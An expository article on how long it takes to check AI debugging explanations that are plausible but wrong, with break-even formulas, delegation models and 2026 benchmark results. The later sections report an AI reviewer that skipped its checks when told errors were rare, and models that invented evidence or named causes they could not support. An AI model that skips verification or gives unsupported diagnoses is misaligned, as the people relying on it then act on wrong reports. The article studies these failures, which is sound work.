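# The cost of checking AI debugging explanations that are plausible but wrong

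## What a debugging hypothesis is and why a near miss takes long to reject

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Developers long diagnosed failures themselves, using tools that showed what the program was doing, but AI systems built on language models now do part of this work. A developer gives the system an error message, or access to the code and logs, and gets back an explanation of the failure, often with a suggested code change. Some of these explanations are right, and some are so plainly wrong that they take almost no time to reject. Others are wrong but fit most of what the developer can see, so somebody either spends time finding the error or misses it.

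A *failure* is behaviour that departs from what the program should do, such as a crash, a wrong total, or a page that never loads. A *fault* is the mistake in the code or configuration that leads to the failure, and a *fix* is a change that removes the fault. In the textbook chapter *Debugging*, Ko instead calls the mistaken code a "defect" and uses "fault" for the wrong state it produces in the running program, such as a counter that holds 0 when it should hold 1. In either case, a mistake in the code produces a wrong value, that value leads to other wrong values, and eventually a user sees something go wrong, perhaps far from the mistake.

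On most teams, a developer submits a fix as a *pull request*, a proposed code change that goes through review before it joins the main code. In *code review*, another developer reads the change, asks questions about it, and approves it or sends it back. The reviewer often has not seen the failure and depends on the written description for the reason for the change.

### The debugging cycle

A debugging hypothesis is a testable statement of what causes a program's wrong behaviour. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller describes debugging as a small version of the scientific method. The developer observes a failure, proposes a cause that fits the observations, works out what else must be true if that cause is right, and tests that prediction. The developer refines the hypothesis if the prediction holds and looks for another if it fails. This repeats until the developer has what Zeller calls a diagnosis,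 an account that explains the failure and predicts that it will vanish after the fix.

Zeller's example is a program that should sort the numbers 11 and 14 but prints 0 and 11. The obvious hypothesis is that the sorting routine introduces the zero. If so, the data should still be correct when the routine starts, with two numbers and a recorded size of two. Zeller paused the program at that point with a debugger, a tool that displays a running program's values, and found three entries (11, 14 and 0) and a size of three. The sorting routine was receiving bad data, so the hypothesis was wrong. When he set the size to two by hand, the program produced the right output. He then traced the wrong size to the line that called the routine, which passed a count one too high. He could reject the hypothesis after one check because it implied specific values that the debugger could display.

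Developers often don't follow this cycle. Starr and Storey (2026), in *Theory of Troubleshooting*, recount research by Vessey in which expert programmers often began without a hypothesis, and sometimes stated one but never evaluated it. Li and Coblenz (2026), in *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, observed 12 professionals working on their own code. They made loose guesses rather than formal hypotheses, and tried to learn only as much about the system as they needed to fix the bug. These findings are a fair objection to the cycle as a description of how developers think, but the objection has less force when a developer is checking an explanation that came from elsewhere. An AI tool's answer is already a causal claim, so the developer starts at the prediction step, whatever their own habits.

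Language models can also run the whole cycle. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) presents AutoSD, a system in which a model writes a hypothesis, a prediction and an experiment, a debugger supplies the observation, and the model judges whether the observation matches the prediction. *Mutation Testing via Iterative Large Language Model-Driven Scientific Debugging* (2025) argues that such step-by-step explanations make the process easier for developers to follow. No doubt they do, but in AutoSD the same model proposes the cause and judges the result, so even a clear record of tests is not an independent check.

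All this assumes that a bug has a correct explanation. For bugs in a single program, that seems safe. Starr and Storey cite an experiment by Böhme and colleagues in which twelve professionals diagnosed 27 real bugs and gave essentially the same explanation for each. But Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter for engineers who keep large services running, says that several factors may jointly cause a failure in a live system, and that engineers can often find only probable causes. It is therefore less clear whether an explanation is wrong for an outage across many services than for a bug in a sorting program.

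### Three kinds of near miss

A near miss is a debugging hypothesis that fits much of the evidence but names the wrong cause, mechanism or remedy.

An explanation can name the right component but the wrong mechanism. *Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (Samir and Rahman, 2026) describes a real bug in the database HBase. Before restoring a table, HBase makes a safety copy. If the restoration fails, it should roll the table back from that copy and then delete the copy, but users found the copy still there. After a successful rollback, the program raises an error and leaves the function before reaching the deletion line. The explanation "the clean-up step is broken" is close to the truth, but a developer who followed it would probably start by reading the deletion code, which is correct.

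An explanation can also point to a real defect that did not cause this failure. Defects are common, and many do no harm. Ko imagines a program that should count from 1 to 10 but starts at 0, and a second defect that skips printing the first value, so the output is correct. Anyone who finds the wrong starting value while investigating some other problem has found a real defect that does not explain that problem. To rule this out, Zeller's lecture slides *Fixing the Defect* require both that the value is wrong and that changing it makes the failure disappear.

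*Debugging Incidents in Google's Distributed Systems* (Chan and Cooper, 2020) describes a similar case from production. During an outage, an engineer noticed that a supporting service was near its quota, suspected a connection, and pushed a configuration change to add more quota. The engineer misunderstood the tool, and the change instead removed a server, which raised error rates in other locations. The service really was near its quota, but the repair described in the paper was to undo that push and reverse bad changes in a back-end service, not to add quota.

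Finally, a developer can find the right cause and still write a fix that only hides the symptom. Zeller calls this "ignorant surgery", and one of the slides shows it in the sorting program. A developer who knows that the routine receives a size one too high could shorten the routine's loop by one. The numbers 11 and 14 then come out in order. But the caller still passes the wrong size, and any other caller that passes the correct size now gets a list whose last element the routine never sorts.

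### An invented example: the full connection pool

In this invented example, a web service has begun to time out. It keeps a pool of 20 open connections to its database. Each request borrows a connection, runs its query and returns it. An AI assistant reads the logs and says the pool is exhausted and needs to be larger.

The pool is full because a query became slower, not because the pool's size changed. The service receives 100 requests a second. Until last week each query took a tenth of a second, so about 10 connections were busy at any moment (100 × 0.1). Then somebody changed the query, and it now takes one second. The same traffic needs 100 connections (100 × 1), but the pool has 20, so requests queue until they time out.

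The developer would need less work to reject an absurd answer, such as one that blames a faulty graphics card when the servers have none, than to reject this one.

| Check | Minutes | "Faulty graphics card" | "Pool too small" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the answer and compare it with the known set-up | 2 | Fails | Fits |
| Look up how many connections are in use | 5 | – | Fits: 20 of 20 |
| Double the pool to 40 and run a load test | 40 | – | Fails: requests still time out |
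| Total time to reject | | 2 | 47 |

The time needed to reject a hypothesis is the total time spent on checks, up to and including the one it fails. An absurd answer fails on something the developer already knows. A near miss passes the quick checks because it shares its easily tested predictions with the true cause, and it fails only at a check where the two explanations predict different results. Here that check was the slowest step. The pool fills up whether a query is slow or the pool is too small, so finding it full in the five-minute check gave no reason to prefer either explanation. The check also did some harm, because the result would feel like confirmation to most people.

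The jump from 5 minutes to 40 illustrates a distinction in Google's chapter between two ways of testing a hypothesis. Engineers can compare it with the observed state of the system, or they can "treat" the system by changing it in a controlled way and watching the result. Looking up a number is observation, while a treatment requires preparing a change, deploying it somewhere safe, generating traffic and waiting. A treatment can also mislead, since the change may have side effects. For example, Google notes that turning on detailed logging can make a slow service slower.

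The developer did learn from the 47 minutes that the pool is full and that doubling it does not help, which is a decent clue to the slow query. A discriminating test, one whose result differs between the two explanations, would have been quicker. The developer could have looked up how long each query holds its connection. But a developer has to have the rival explanation in mind to think of that test, and the assistant offered only one explanation.

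### Where debugging time goes

How much time can be lost this way depends on how debugging time is split between short and long episodes. In *What constitutes debugging?*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2023) analysed recordings of 11 professional developers who streamed their work on open-source projects. They identified 89 debugging episodes, each running from the start of an investigation until the developer fixed the defect or gave up. The median episode lasted four minutes. The longest 23 episodes, about a quarter of the total, had a median of 19 minutes and took up 79% of all debugging time.

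Samir and Rahman cite Alaboudi and LaToza's study for the claim that 79% of debugging time went into long episodes "dedicated to locating and diagnosing bugs". The original does not go that far. It found that developers spent 43% of their time in the long episodes editing code and 20% testing the program, and that no single activity dominated. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the editing figure includes all the time a developer spent in a file they went on to change, even the time spent reading it. The 43% must therefore include some diagnosis, but the study cannot show how much because it recorded developers' activities and not their purposes.

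Li and Coblenz sorted debugging time by purpose. Across 17 tasks and about 11 hours, their developers spent 12% of the time reproducing the failure, 57% diagnosing it, 13% writing a fix and 18% validating the fix. In 9 of the 17 tasks, they returned to diagnosis after testing a first fix. This is better evidence that diagnosis takes most of the time, though the sample is small and the developers were thinking aloud, which can slow people down.

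A survey gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code*, Hirsch and Hofer (2021) collected 102 answers about recently fixed bugs. Locating the fault took 4.4 hours on average, compared with 3.0 for reproducing the failure and 2.1 for the fix. The median times to locate and to fix were both one hour. A few very long searches raised the average time to locate, many of them for memory and concurrency bugs (mistakes in handling memory, or in coordinating tasks that run at the same time), which took a median of four hours to locate. The respondents, largely former fellow students of Hirsch and Hofer, estimated these times from memory.

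So the typical bug is quick, and most debugging time goes into a minority of hard ones. The time also varies with the defect's origin. In the 2023 study, defects that developers had introduced or triggered while working took a median of three minutes, while defects already listed in a project's issue tracker took 29 minutes. *An Exploratory Study of Debugging Episodes* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that five of the ten episodes on reported defects ended without a fix. Developers probably most want an AI tool's opinion on bugs like these, where a wrong opinion can also waste the most time.

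None of these studies timed how long developers pursued a wrong explanation before dropping it. Developers' own hypotheses are often wrong, so some of the 57% must be time spent on wrong ones, but nobody has measured how much. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) gives an anecdote about a programmer who spent around 20 minutes on incorrect suggestions from Stack Overflow, such as looking for typos and switching compilers. Two people watching the programmer's stream then suggested that the program was not properly linked to a library it needed, and a three-word search led to the fix.

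### Time lost and errors let through

The 47 minutes are time lost to a near miss before it was rejected. A near miss also does harm when people accept it. Suppose the developer in the invented case had raised the pool to 120 connections instead of 40, and the database had handled them. The load test would have passed, because the traffic needs only 100. The developer would have reported in the pull request that the pool was full, that it is now larger and that the timeouts have stopped. A reviewer who checked each statement would have found it true, but the slow query would still be there. Before the query changed, 20 connections could serve 200 requests a second. Now 120 connections could serve only 120, so the timeouts would return when traffic grew by a fifth.

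Developers who spend less time checking explanations are more likely to accept wrong ones. A developer who stops after seeing the full pool spends 7 minutes instead of 47, but sends the wrong diagnosis on to review. A record of time lost to wrong explanations therefore means little without a count of the wrong explanations the developers accepted, because a team that checks nothing loses no time checking.

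## When checking costs more than doing the work

An AI tool saves a developer time overall if its right answers save more time than its wrong ones waste. The *break-even accuracy* is the share of answers that must be right for the time saved to equal the time lost. Below that accuracy, the developer would work faster without the tool.

### The break-even condition

Suppose a developer always checks the AI's hypothesis first, and the check is always accurate. Let p be the share of hypotheses that are right and D the minutes the developer needs to diagnose the bug unaided. Checking takes Vc minutes if the hypothesis is right and Vw minutes if it is wrong.

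If the hypothesis is right, the developer is finished after Vc minutes. If it is wrong, the developer spends Vw minutes rejecting it and still has to diagnose the bug, which makes Vw + D. The average time per bug is therefore

p × Vc + (1 − p) × (Vw + D)

The AI saves time when this is less than D. Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling D leaves

p × Vc + (1 − p) × Vw < p × D

The left side is the average time spent checking, and the right side is the diagnosis time that right answers make unnecessary. Collecting the terms in p gives the break-even condition:

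p > Vw / (Vw + D − Vc)

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Program Repair*, asked people to judge machine-written code fixes. Judging took an average of 7.3 minutes for a right fix and 10.3 for a wrong one, while a comparison group without the fixes took 21.8 minutes per bug. Fixes are not the same as hypotheses, but these times can serve as stand-ins. With them, checking breaks even when about 42% of hypotheses are right, from 10.3 / (10.3 + 21.8 − 7.3).

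If right and wrong answers take equally long to check, the condition simplifies to p > V / D. A check that takes a quarter as long as the diagnosis saves time on average if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which is about AI in regulated firms, reaches the same conclusion without the algebra. A tool that extracts fields from documents is worthwhile even if somebody reviews all its output, but a tool for judgement-heavy work is not, because checking takes nearly as much work as deciding.

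When checking a right answer takes as long as the diagnosis, no accuracy is high enough. This could easily happen with small bugs. The median debugging episode in Alaboudi and LaToza's recordings lasted four minutes, and a developer who spent 7.3 minutes confirming a correct explanation of such a bug would lose time. (Explanations of easy bugs are probably quicker to check, though, so the loss may be rare.)

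Checking time also limits what a perfect tool could achieve. With the timings above, an AI that was always right would make diagnosis at most about three times faster (21.8 / 7.3). *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) calculates the same kind of limit for GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes to do one of these tasks and 109 minutes to review a draft, and OpenAI's model GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write one. Even if every draft were acceptable, the work would go at most 3.6 times faster. Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the expert's own work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the work goes only 1.12 times faster. The break-even accuracy here is 28% (113.5 / 404), so 39% is enough to save time, but not much.

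Near misses raise Vw in this formula. In the invented connection-pool example, the developer took 2 minutes to reject the absurd answer and 47 to reject the near miss. With the other two timings left at 7.3 and 21.8 minutes, a tool whose errors were all absurd would break even at 12% accuracy, while one whose errors were all near misses would need 76%. A developer could lose less time by abandoning long checks, but one tool could still save time while another, equally accurate, wasted it, so an accuracy score alone is not enough to tell whether a tool saves time.

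### Errors that pass the check

So far developers have caught every wrong answer. The people in Zhang and colleagues' experiment accepted 76% of the wrong fixes. This share is the *miss rate*, m. A developer who misses an error skips the unaided diagnosis for now, but somebody has to deal with the error later, at a cost of R minutes. The average cost of a wrong answer becomes

W = Vw + (1 − m) × D + m × R

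and the AI saves time when

p > (W − D) / (W − Vc)

The experiment did not measure later rework, so R is an assumption. If R is 60 minutes, W is 10.3 + 5.2 + 45.6, or 61.1 minutes, and the break-even accuracy rises from 42% to about 73%. Other values of R give very different answers.

| Later rework per accepted error | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| None counted | AI saves time at any accuracy |
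| 21.8 minutes | 42% |
| 60 minutes | 73% |
| 4 hours | 92% |
| 10 hours | 97% |

The top row gives the time a stopwatch would record, which excludes rework. By that measure, a wrong answer takes up 15.5 minutes on average, less than the 21.8 minutes of unaided diagnosis. An AI that was always wrong would then appear to save time, because developers would accept three quarters of its answers and stop looking.

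Lijo avoids guessing R, the time it takes to correct an accepted error, by working out how large it can get before the tool stops saving time overall. This limit is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra errors let through per task. With the same timings and an AI that is right half the time, the developer's own time falls from 21.8 minutes to 11.4, a saving of 10.4, and 38 bugs in every 100 end up with a wrong fix. Dividing 10.4 by 0.38 gives 27, so the tool saves time overall only if correcting an accepted error takes less than 27 minutes.

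Lijo applies this to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen to be hard for the AI model GPT-4. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per 100 tasks, so the AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to undo, which seems unlikely for advice a client has already acted on.

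The 73% break-even rests on three simplifications, which don't all shift it in the same direction. The calculation assumes that developers never reject a correct fix. In the experiment they rejected 9% of correct fixes, which would raise the break-even to 76%. The calculation also assumes that prompting takes no time. Adding five minutes for writing prompts and waiting would raise the break-even from 73% to 82%.

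The assumption that unaided diagnosis is always right has a larger effect. It makes the AI look worse than it should, because it counts the time lost to the AI's missed errors but not to unaided developers' errors. Only 70% of the comparison group's fixes were correct. If each wrong fix also leads to 60 minutes of rework, the time per bug without the AI rises from 21.8 to 40 minutes, and the break-even falls from 73% to 44%.

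The timings are uncertain. The comparison group had a list of likely bug locations, so its members had some help. People who received a correct fix took 7.3 minutes to judge it but 19.8 minutes to finish the whole task. If 19.8 is the better value for Vc, the first break-even is 84% instead of 42%. The 42% and 73% figures are therefore not estimates for any real team, but a team that measured its own values could use the same formulas.

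### Why a developer may sensibly check too little

The developer who accepts a wrong diagnosis often doesn't do the rework, which may fall to a colleague on call months later. The top row of the table, where the AI always saves time, therefore applies to the developer who accepted the diagnosis, while a lower row applies to their employer. With 60 minutes of rework, an AI that is less than 73% accurate saves that developer time but loses the employer time overall.

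*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a general model of this conflict. A worker chooses d, the probability of delegating a task to the AI instead of doing it by hand, and s, the effort spent checking the AI's output. Both range from 0 to 1. A detection function, φ(s), gives the chance that a check catches an error. It is zero without effort and rises with effort, with diminishing returns. One common choice is φ(s) = 1 − e^(−αs), where α is the worker's skill at checking. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand.

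In the notation used above, with V(s) for the cost of checking and the AI itself free to run, the expected cost of a task is

cost(d, s) = (1 − d) × D + d × [V(s) + (1 − p) × φ(s) × D]

The part before the plus sign is time spent on manual work, and the part after it is time spent checking, plus time spent redoing the task whenever the AI is wrong and the worker notices. For a worker who delegates everything and catches every error, the total is V + (1 − p) × D, the same as in the break-even calculation that uses one checking time for all answers.

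The worker also cares whether the task ends well. If h is the worker's own success rate, the probability of success is

P(d, s) = (1 − d) × h + d × [p + (1 − p) × φ(s) × h]

The worker gains a benefit b from success, suffers a loss ℓ from failure and pays the cost, so the worker's utility is b × P − ℓ × (1 − P) − cost. In both formulas d only ever multiplies other terms and never appears squared. The utility can therefore be written as

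U = g + d × f(s)

where g is the utility of working by hand and f(s) is the gain from delegating with checking effort s. Plotted against d, this is a straight line, and a straight line between 0 and 1 is highest at one of its ends. If f is positive the worker should delegate every task, and if it is negative the worker should delegate none. A tiny change in the worker's skill or the AI's accuracy can push f from just below zero to just above it, and the best choice then jumps from no delegation to full delegation. The worker ends up in one of three positions: manual work, delegation with checking, or delegation without it.

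Huang and colleagues use illustrative numbers to show how an employer can lose when a worker delegates to an AI without checking its work. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, and the employer bears only 30% of the worker's effort cost. Delegating without checking lowers the chance of success by ten points, which loses the worker 1.4 units. So a worker who is poor at checking should delegate everything, unchecked, as soon as doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. At that point the value of the work to the employer drops from about 7.1 units per task to 4.9, even though the worker knows that the AI is wrong 35% of the time.

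Workers who are good at checking do check, but less than their employer would like, because the employer gains more from each error caught and loses less from the effort. The workers stop adding effort when a little more would burden them as much as it benefits them. With the same numbers, if a fairly good checker (α = 0.5) has manual work that costs 2 units, the best level of checking effort is about 0.72 for the worker, while the employer would prefer the maximum of 1.

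A better AI can make the work worse. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, delegating without checking costs the worker only 0.7 units. A poor checker whose manual work costs 1 unit then switches from doing the task by hand, with a 75% success rate, to delegating it, with a 70% success rate. One remedy in the model is for the employer to pay workers directly for checking, if it can observe whether they check. A small reward widened the range of workers who checked, though it helped more at some levels of ability than at others.

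The model's sudden jump depends on utility being linear in d. When Huang and colleagues added a small penalty that grew with the square of d, a band of partial delegation appeared between the extremes. Varying the difficulty of tasks also blurred the boundaries. Developers hand over some bugs and keep others, so a real team's records would probably show a gradual change rather than a sudden jump. The conflict between worker and employer remained after both changes, and it matters more for debugging than the jump does.

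There is little evidence from real work. Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data on one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone was right on 44.7% of cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. With the AI, the clinician's time per case fell by about a third. This combination of faster work and lower accuracy is the risk that the model describes. But the fitted values implied that this clinician would have preferred to work without the AI, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

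A developer who overestimates the AI will check even less. In a related model, Lijo supposes that finding an error takes five minutes of checking on average and that each missed error leads to ten hours of lost time. A worker who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are then spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes per task once the extra errors are counted.

### Checking capacity as a limit on growth

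Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the argument from one workplace to the whole economy. They claim that growth will come to depend less on how much work AI can do than on how much of it people can check. For every task they compare the cost of automating it, which falls as computing power and data grow, with the cost of verifying the result:

cost to verify = w × t / S

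Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the result is known to be right or wrong, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compiler reports an error within milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to become apparent. Experience lets an expert foresee the outcome without waiting for it, but wages also rise with experience, possibly faster than the expert's speed does.

A firm checks a task only if the cost is below its checking budget for that task. When a task is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, competition pushes firms to use the AI's output unchecked, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the damage. The firm's conflict with those people is the same as a worker's conflict with an employer. Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good checkers to shrink, because people gain experience by doing the routine work that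 AI takes over.

Only some debugging fits this picture. If a fault makes a test fail, t is short and checking is easy, but t is much longer if a wrong fix passes the tests, as a large enough connection pool would have. An article from MIT Sloan applies the argument to software, where AI systems already produce more code than any one person can realistically audit and "often, the code ships anyway".

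The claim about growth comes from a formal model, not measurements, and is partly true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as ordinary execution once it becomes measurable, and their example is passing a unit test (an automatic test of one small piece of code). "Verification" then covers only the checks that nobody has yet automated. Those checks are bound to be scarce, but the model doesn't show how much of this work debugging involves.

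### Whether AI makes checking cheaper too

Tests and AI reviewers can also check code, so the human effort spent on checking could fall. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026), discussing companies that assemble services from AI agents, argues that if checking is hard only because nobody has invested in tools for it, it should become less of an obstacle as the tools improve.

Halving both checking times would cut the first break-even from 42% to 22%, but the second, with the 76% miss rate and an hour of rework, only from 73% to 65%. Even if checking took no time, the second would be 57%, because most of the lost time comes from errors developers accept. With these numbers, a tool that caught every error but saved no checking time would help more, lowering the second break-even to 42%.

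Automatic tests catch errors, and *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts routine bug fixes among the easiest work to hand over because an AI can run the tests and try again. But somebody still has to specify the right behaviour. The developer's shortened loop in Zeller's sorting program would have passed any test that compared the printed numbers with 11 and 14. Only a test that called the routine with the correct size would have rejected it, and a person who believed the wrong explanation would have no reason to write one.

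*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that better AI lets one person produce many more plausible results, but each result needs its own check, and checking complex scientific claims is harder to do in parallel than generating them. This is less of a problem for software, since machines can run thousands of tests at once. The argument applies better to the explanation in a pull request, which a person has to read and compare with the evidence.

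AI checkers also cost money. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), checking every step of a coding agent's work cost between 2.1 and 3.9 times as much as running the agent without checks. Checking only some steps kept the cost close to the original if the checks were sparse or shortened the agent's run enough. These are only computing costs, and doubling them could still be worthwhile if it saved a developer ten minutes.

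A more serious problem is that an AI checker may miss the same errors as the AI it checks. Catalini and colleagues warn that more work would then look verified while still containing those errors. AutoSD has this weakness because one model judges its own hypotheses.

An AI checker may also skip the check. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up as many as nine lines in the original accounts, and its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and each missed error. When told the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, and it switched between the two close to the rate at which a full check became worthwhile. Huang and colleagues' model has a similar jump, but in delegation rather than checking. When Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of briefs were wrong and the true rate was 30%,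 it usually checked nothing, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate.

The reviewer corrected the figure every time it looked up a line that exposed the error. That is encouraging for work where a record holds the right answer. A debugging hypothesis is harder to check this way, because one that is wrong but close to right agrees with most of the records a reviewer could look up.

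Lijo calculates that checking an AI's answers stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of them are wrong, assuming an error takes five minutes to find and ten hours to repair if it slips through. But to be 95% confident that an AI has reached that level on a given kind of task, somebody would have to check 352 of its answers and find no errors.

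## How often AI diagnoses are plausible but wrong

In tests published in 2026, the share of AI diagnoses that were correct ranged from almost none to about 90%. The strongest models did far better than small ones, but the results also depended on how much evidence a model could examine and what the researchers accepted as a right answer. Most of the tests involved *root cause analysis*, tracing a failure back to the fault that started it, usually in a system of many connected services.

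### Possible paths to the wrong cause

The lowest figures come from small models. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) tested six models that anyone can download and run on 300 recorded faults from two systems, for a total of 48,000 runs. In each run, the model received alerts drawn from the system's logs, measurements and records of calls between services, along with a map of the system or tools for exploring one. It then had to give three ranked hypotheses, each naming a faulty component, the type of fault and the path along which it spread.

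The best of the six was a version of Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters. One of its three hypotheses had the right component and fault type for 36% of faults in a system with 24 components, and for 9% in a system with 60. Its top-ranked hypothesis was right at most 31% of the time in the smaller system and less than 4% in the larger one.

A developer who checked the wrong answers against a map of the system would often have found no error. In one set-up on the larger system, 54% of Llama 3.3's top answers followed connections that actually exist, but only 0.3% named both the right component and the right fault type.

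Riddell and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes into 16 kinds.

| Area | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| Running the investigation | Keeping a claim that later evidence contradicts; treating an assumed tool result as real; speculating at length; repeating steps without progress; arithmetic errors |
| Knowledge of such systems | Misreading a measurement; blaming the component that reports a symptom; blaming one copy of a service without evidence that singles it out; choosing evidence arbitrarily |
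| General reasoning | Inventing evidence; getting the order of events wrong; claiming an unsupported causal link; relying on weak evidence; fixing on an early hypothesis; logical fallacies; self-contradiction |

GPT-5 then looked for these mistakes in the records of 3,073 runs and found about five per run. Two of the researchers checked 30 of its judgements. Four mistakes best predicted a wrong answer: fixating on an early hypothesis, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a claim that later evidence contradicted. Each was associated with at least a 45% lower chance of a right answer. This doesn't show that the mistakes caused the wrong answers, since a fault that is hard to diagnose could lead to both the repetition and the wrong answer. The mistakes could still serve as warning signs, but a developer who receives only the final explanation will miss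 repetition and ignored evidence, which appear only in the full record of the run.

Runs with a poorly supported hypothesis were more likely than other runs to also contain a correct one, apparently because the models had to give three hypotheses and added weak alternatives to a good first answer.

### Answers that restate the symptoms

A model can also produce a convincing diagnosis by restating the failure in technical terms. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, and had models predict the root cause from a title and a summary of the symptoms. In results published in October 2026, they checked by hand 375 predictions from GPT-4.1, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Of these, 99 (26.4%) were right, and only seven of those matched the engineers'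 account precisely.

In one incident, customers of Google Cloud and Google Workspace could not attach files to support requests for five and a half hours. The cause was a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads incoming traffic across servers. The model's diagnosis was instead "a failure in the file upload functionality", probably in "the backend service, API, or database handling file uploads". This diagnosis only repeats the symptom and lists places where such a fault might be.

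The prediction still scored well on automatic measures, which compare a model's text with the engineers' own account. Engineers often write root causes in the form "A due to B", where A is what users saw and B is the fault. The model could copy A from the summary, so phrases such as "file upload" raised its score even though B was wrong. On BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning, GPT-4.1 averaged between 80 and 82 points out of 100 on each of the five sets of reports, and the weakest of the eight models averaged 77 to 79. A hand count found GPT-4.1 right in 34 of 125 cases, so a high BERTScore is weak evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

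The models also rarely declined to name a cause, doing so in only 16 of the 276 wrong predictions and giving a wrong cause in the other 260. Low accuracy is partly a result of the task, because a short summary of symptoms may contain no trace of the real cause. The summary of the upload incident, for example, contained nothing that pointed to a load balancer. In such cases, the useful answer is that the evidence is insufficient. The models may have named a cause anyway because the task asked for one, but developers usually ask for one too.

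### Stronger models with access to the evidence

Newer models are right much more often when they can search the evidence themselves. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 90 failures from eight public datasets and asked models which service, running copy of a service or machine was at fault. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, GPT-6.1 Sol put the right component first in 87.0% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 86.7% and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna in 68.9%. The results date from October 2026 and exclude some other leading models, such as Fable, Opus and Argon, because of budget limits.

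One of their cases shows how a near miss can arise. In an online shop, the cart service calls an inventory service to check stock. A fault cut the inventory service off, so it refused the cart's calls. The cart's error rate rose sharply, while the inventory service reported no errors and stopped receiving calls. Two published diagnostic agents, which follow partly fixed procedures, identified the cart as the cause. One never read the logs, where the cart had recorded the refused connections. The other inspected only the calls each service received, so it could not detect that a service had stopped receiving them. Both agents used GPT-6 Luna, but the same model named the inventory service when it could choose what to read. An explanation that names the cart would match the error rates, which a developer would probably look at first.

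Repeating a diagnosis can expose unreliable answers, but this works less well with a stronger model. Over three runs, Luna was right in some runs and wrong in others on 32 to 36% of cases, compared with 7 to 8% for Sol, the stronger model. Sol was wrong on about 13 to 16% of cases in any one run, so most of its errors must have been on cases it got wrong in all three.

Naming the right component is also easier than explaining the failure. In *Beyond Fault Localization* (August 2026), Lu, Fang and colleagues reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right service in 90% of 500 cases. They also compared its account of how each fault spread with a map they had prepared and checked by hand, scoring the account from 0 to 1 and deducting for anything the model invented or left out. When Sonnet had named the right service, it averaged 0.82 for identifying the affected services but only 0.67 for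 the links between them.

Replacing Qwen 3.5 with Sonnet, a stronger model, raised the share of services identified correctly from 79% to 90% but barely changed the score of 0.66 for links between services. Better models may therefore still name the right component but the wrong mechanism, and a benchmark that checks only the component would count those diagnoses as correct. Sonnet named the wrong service in 50 cases. Its most common mistake, in 86% of these cases, was to misread which side of a call a measurement described, which can reverse cause and effect. In 54%, it claimed that a fault had passed between two services without testing that link.

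*From Anomalies to Failures* (September 2026), a study of how well models diagnose failed runs by AI agents, similarly found that GPT-5.5 was better at describing individual errors than at connecting them into an exact causal account.

Near misses can still be useful, however. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) tested how well models could find where AI agents had gone wrong while operating a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In the main set of 144 failed runs, the best debugger, which used Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the right broad category of mistake 53.5% of the time, but both the exact step and the exact type only 19.4% of the time. Some of its other answers were what the paper calls "a plausible alternative causal explanation". Some of these may be defensible, since the human annotators initially disagreed about the step in 14% of cases.

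The debugger's diagnoses helped even though most of them did not match the human ones exactly. Agents that continued from a failed attempt completed 12.5% of tasks with no diagnosis, 21.5% with the debugger's and 29.2% with a human's. But an agent can easily try out a doubtful diagnosis, while a developer who has to spend 40 minutes on a load test to check one may not benefit overall.

### Explanations of bugs that do not exist

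Root cause analysis starts from a known failure, but an AI tool that reviews new code must first decide whether there is a fault at all, and it can write a detailed explanation of one that does not exist. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often this happens with six models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. In November 2026, the models reviewed short Python or Java programs, 424 correct and 612 buggy, against written requirements.

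The models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs when they gave only a verdict, 14.0% when they also had to explain it, and 16.0% when they had to explain it and propose a fix. They missed few bugs, accepting 1.0% of buggy programs with a verdict alone and 0.8% with an explanation and a fix.

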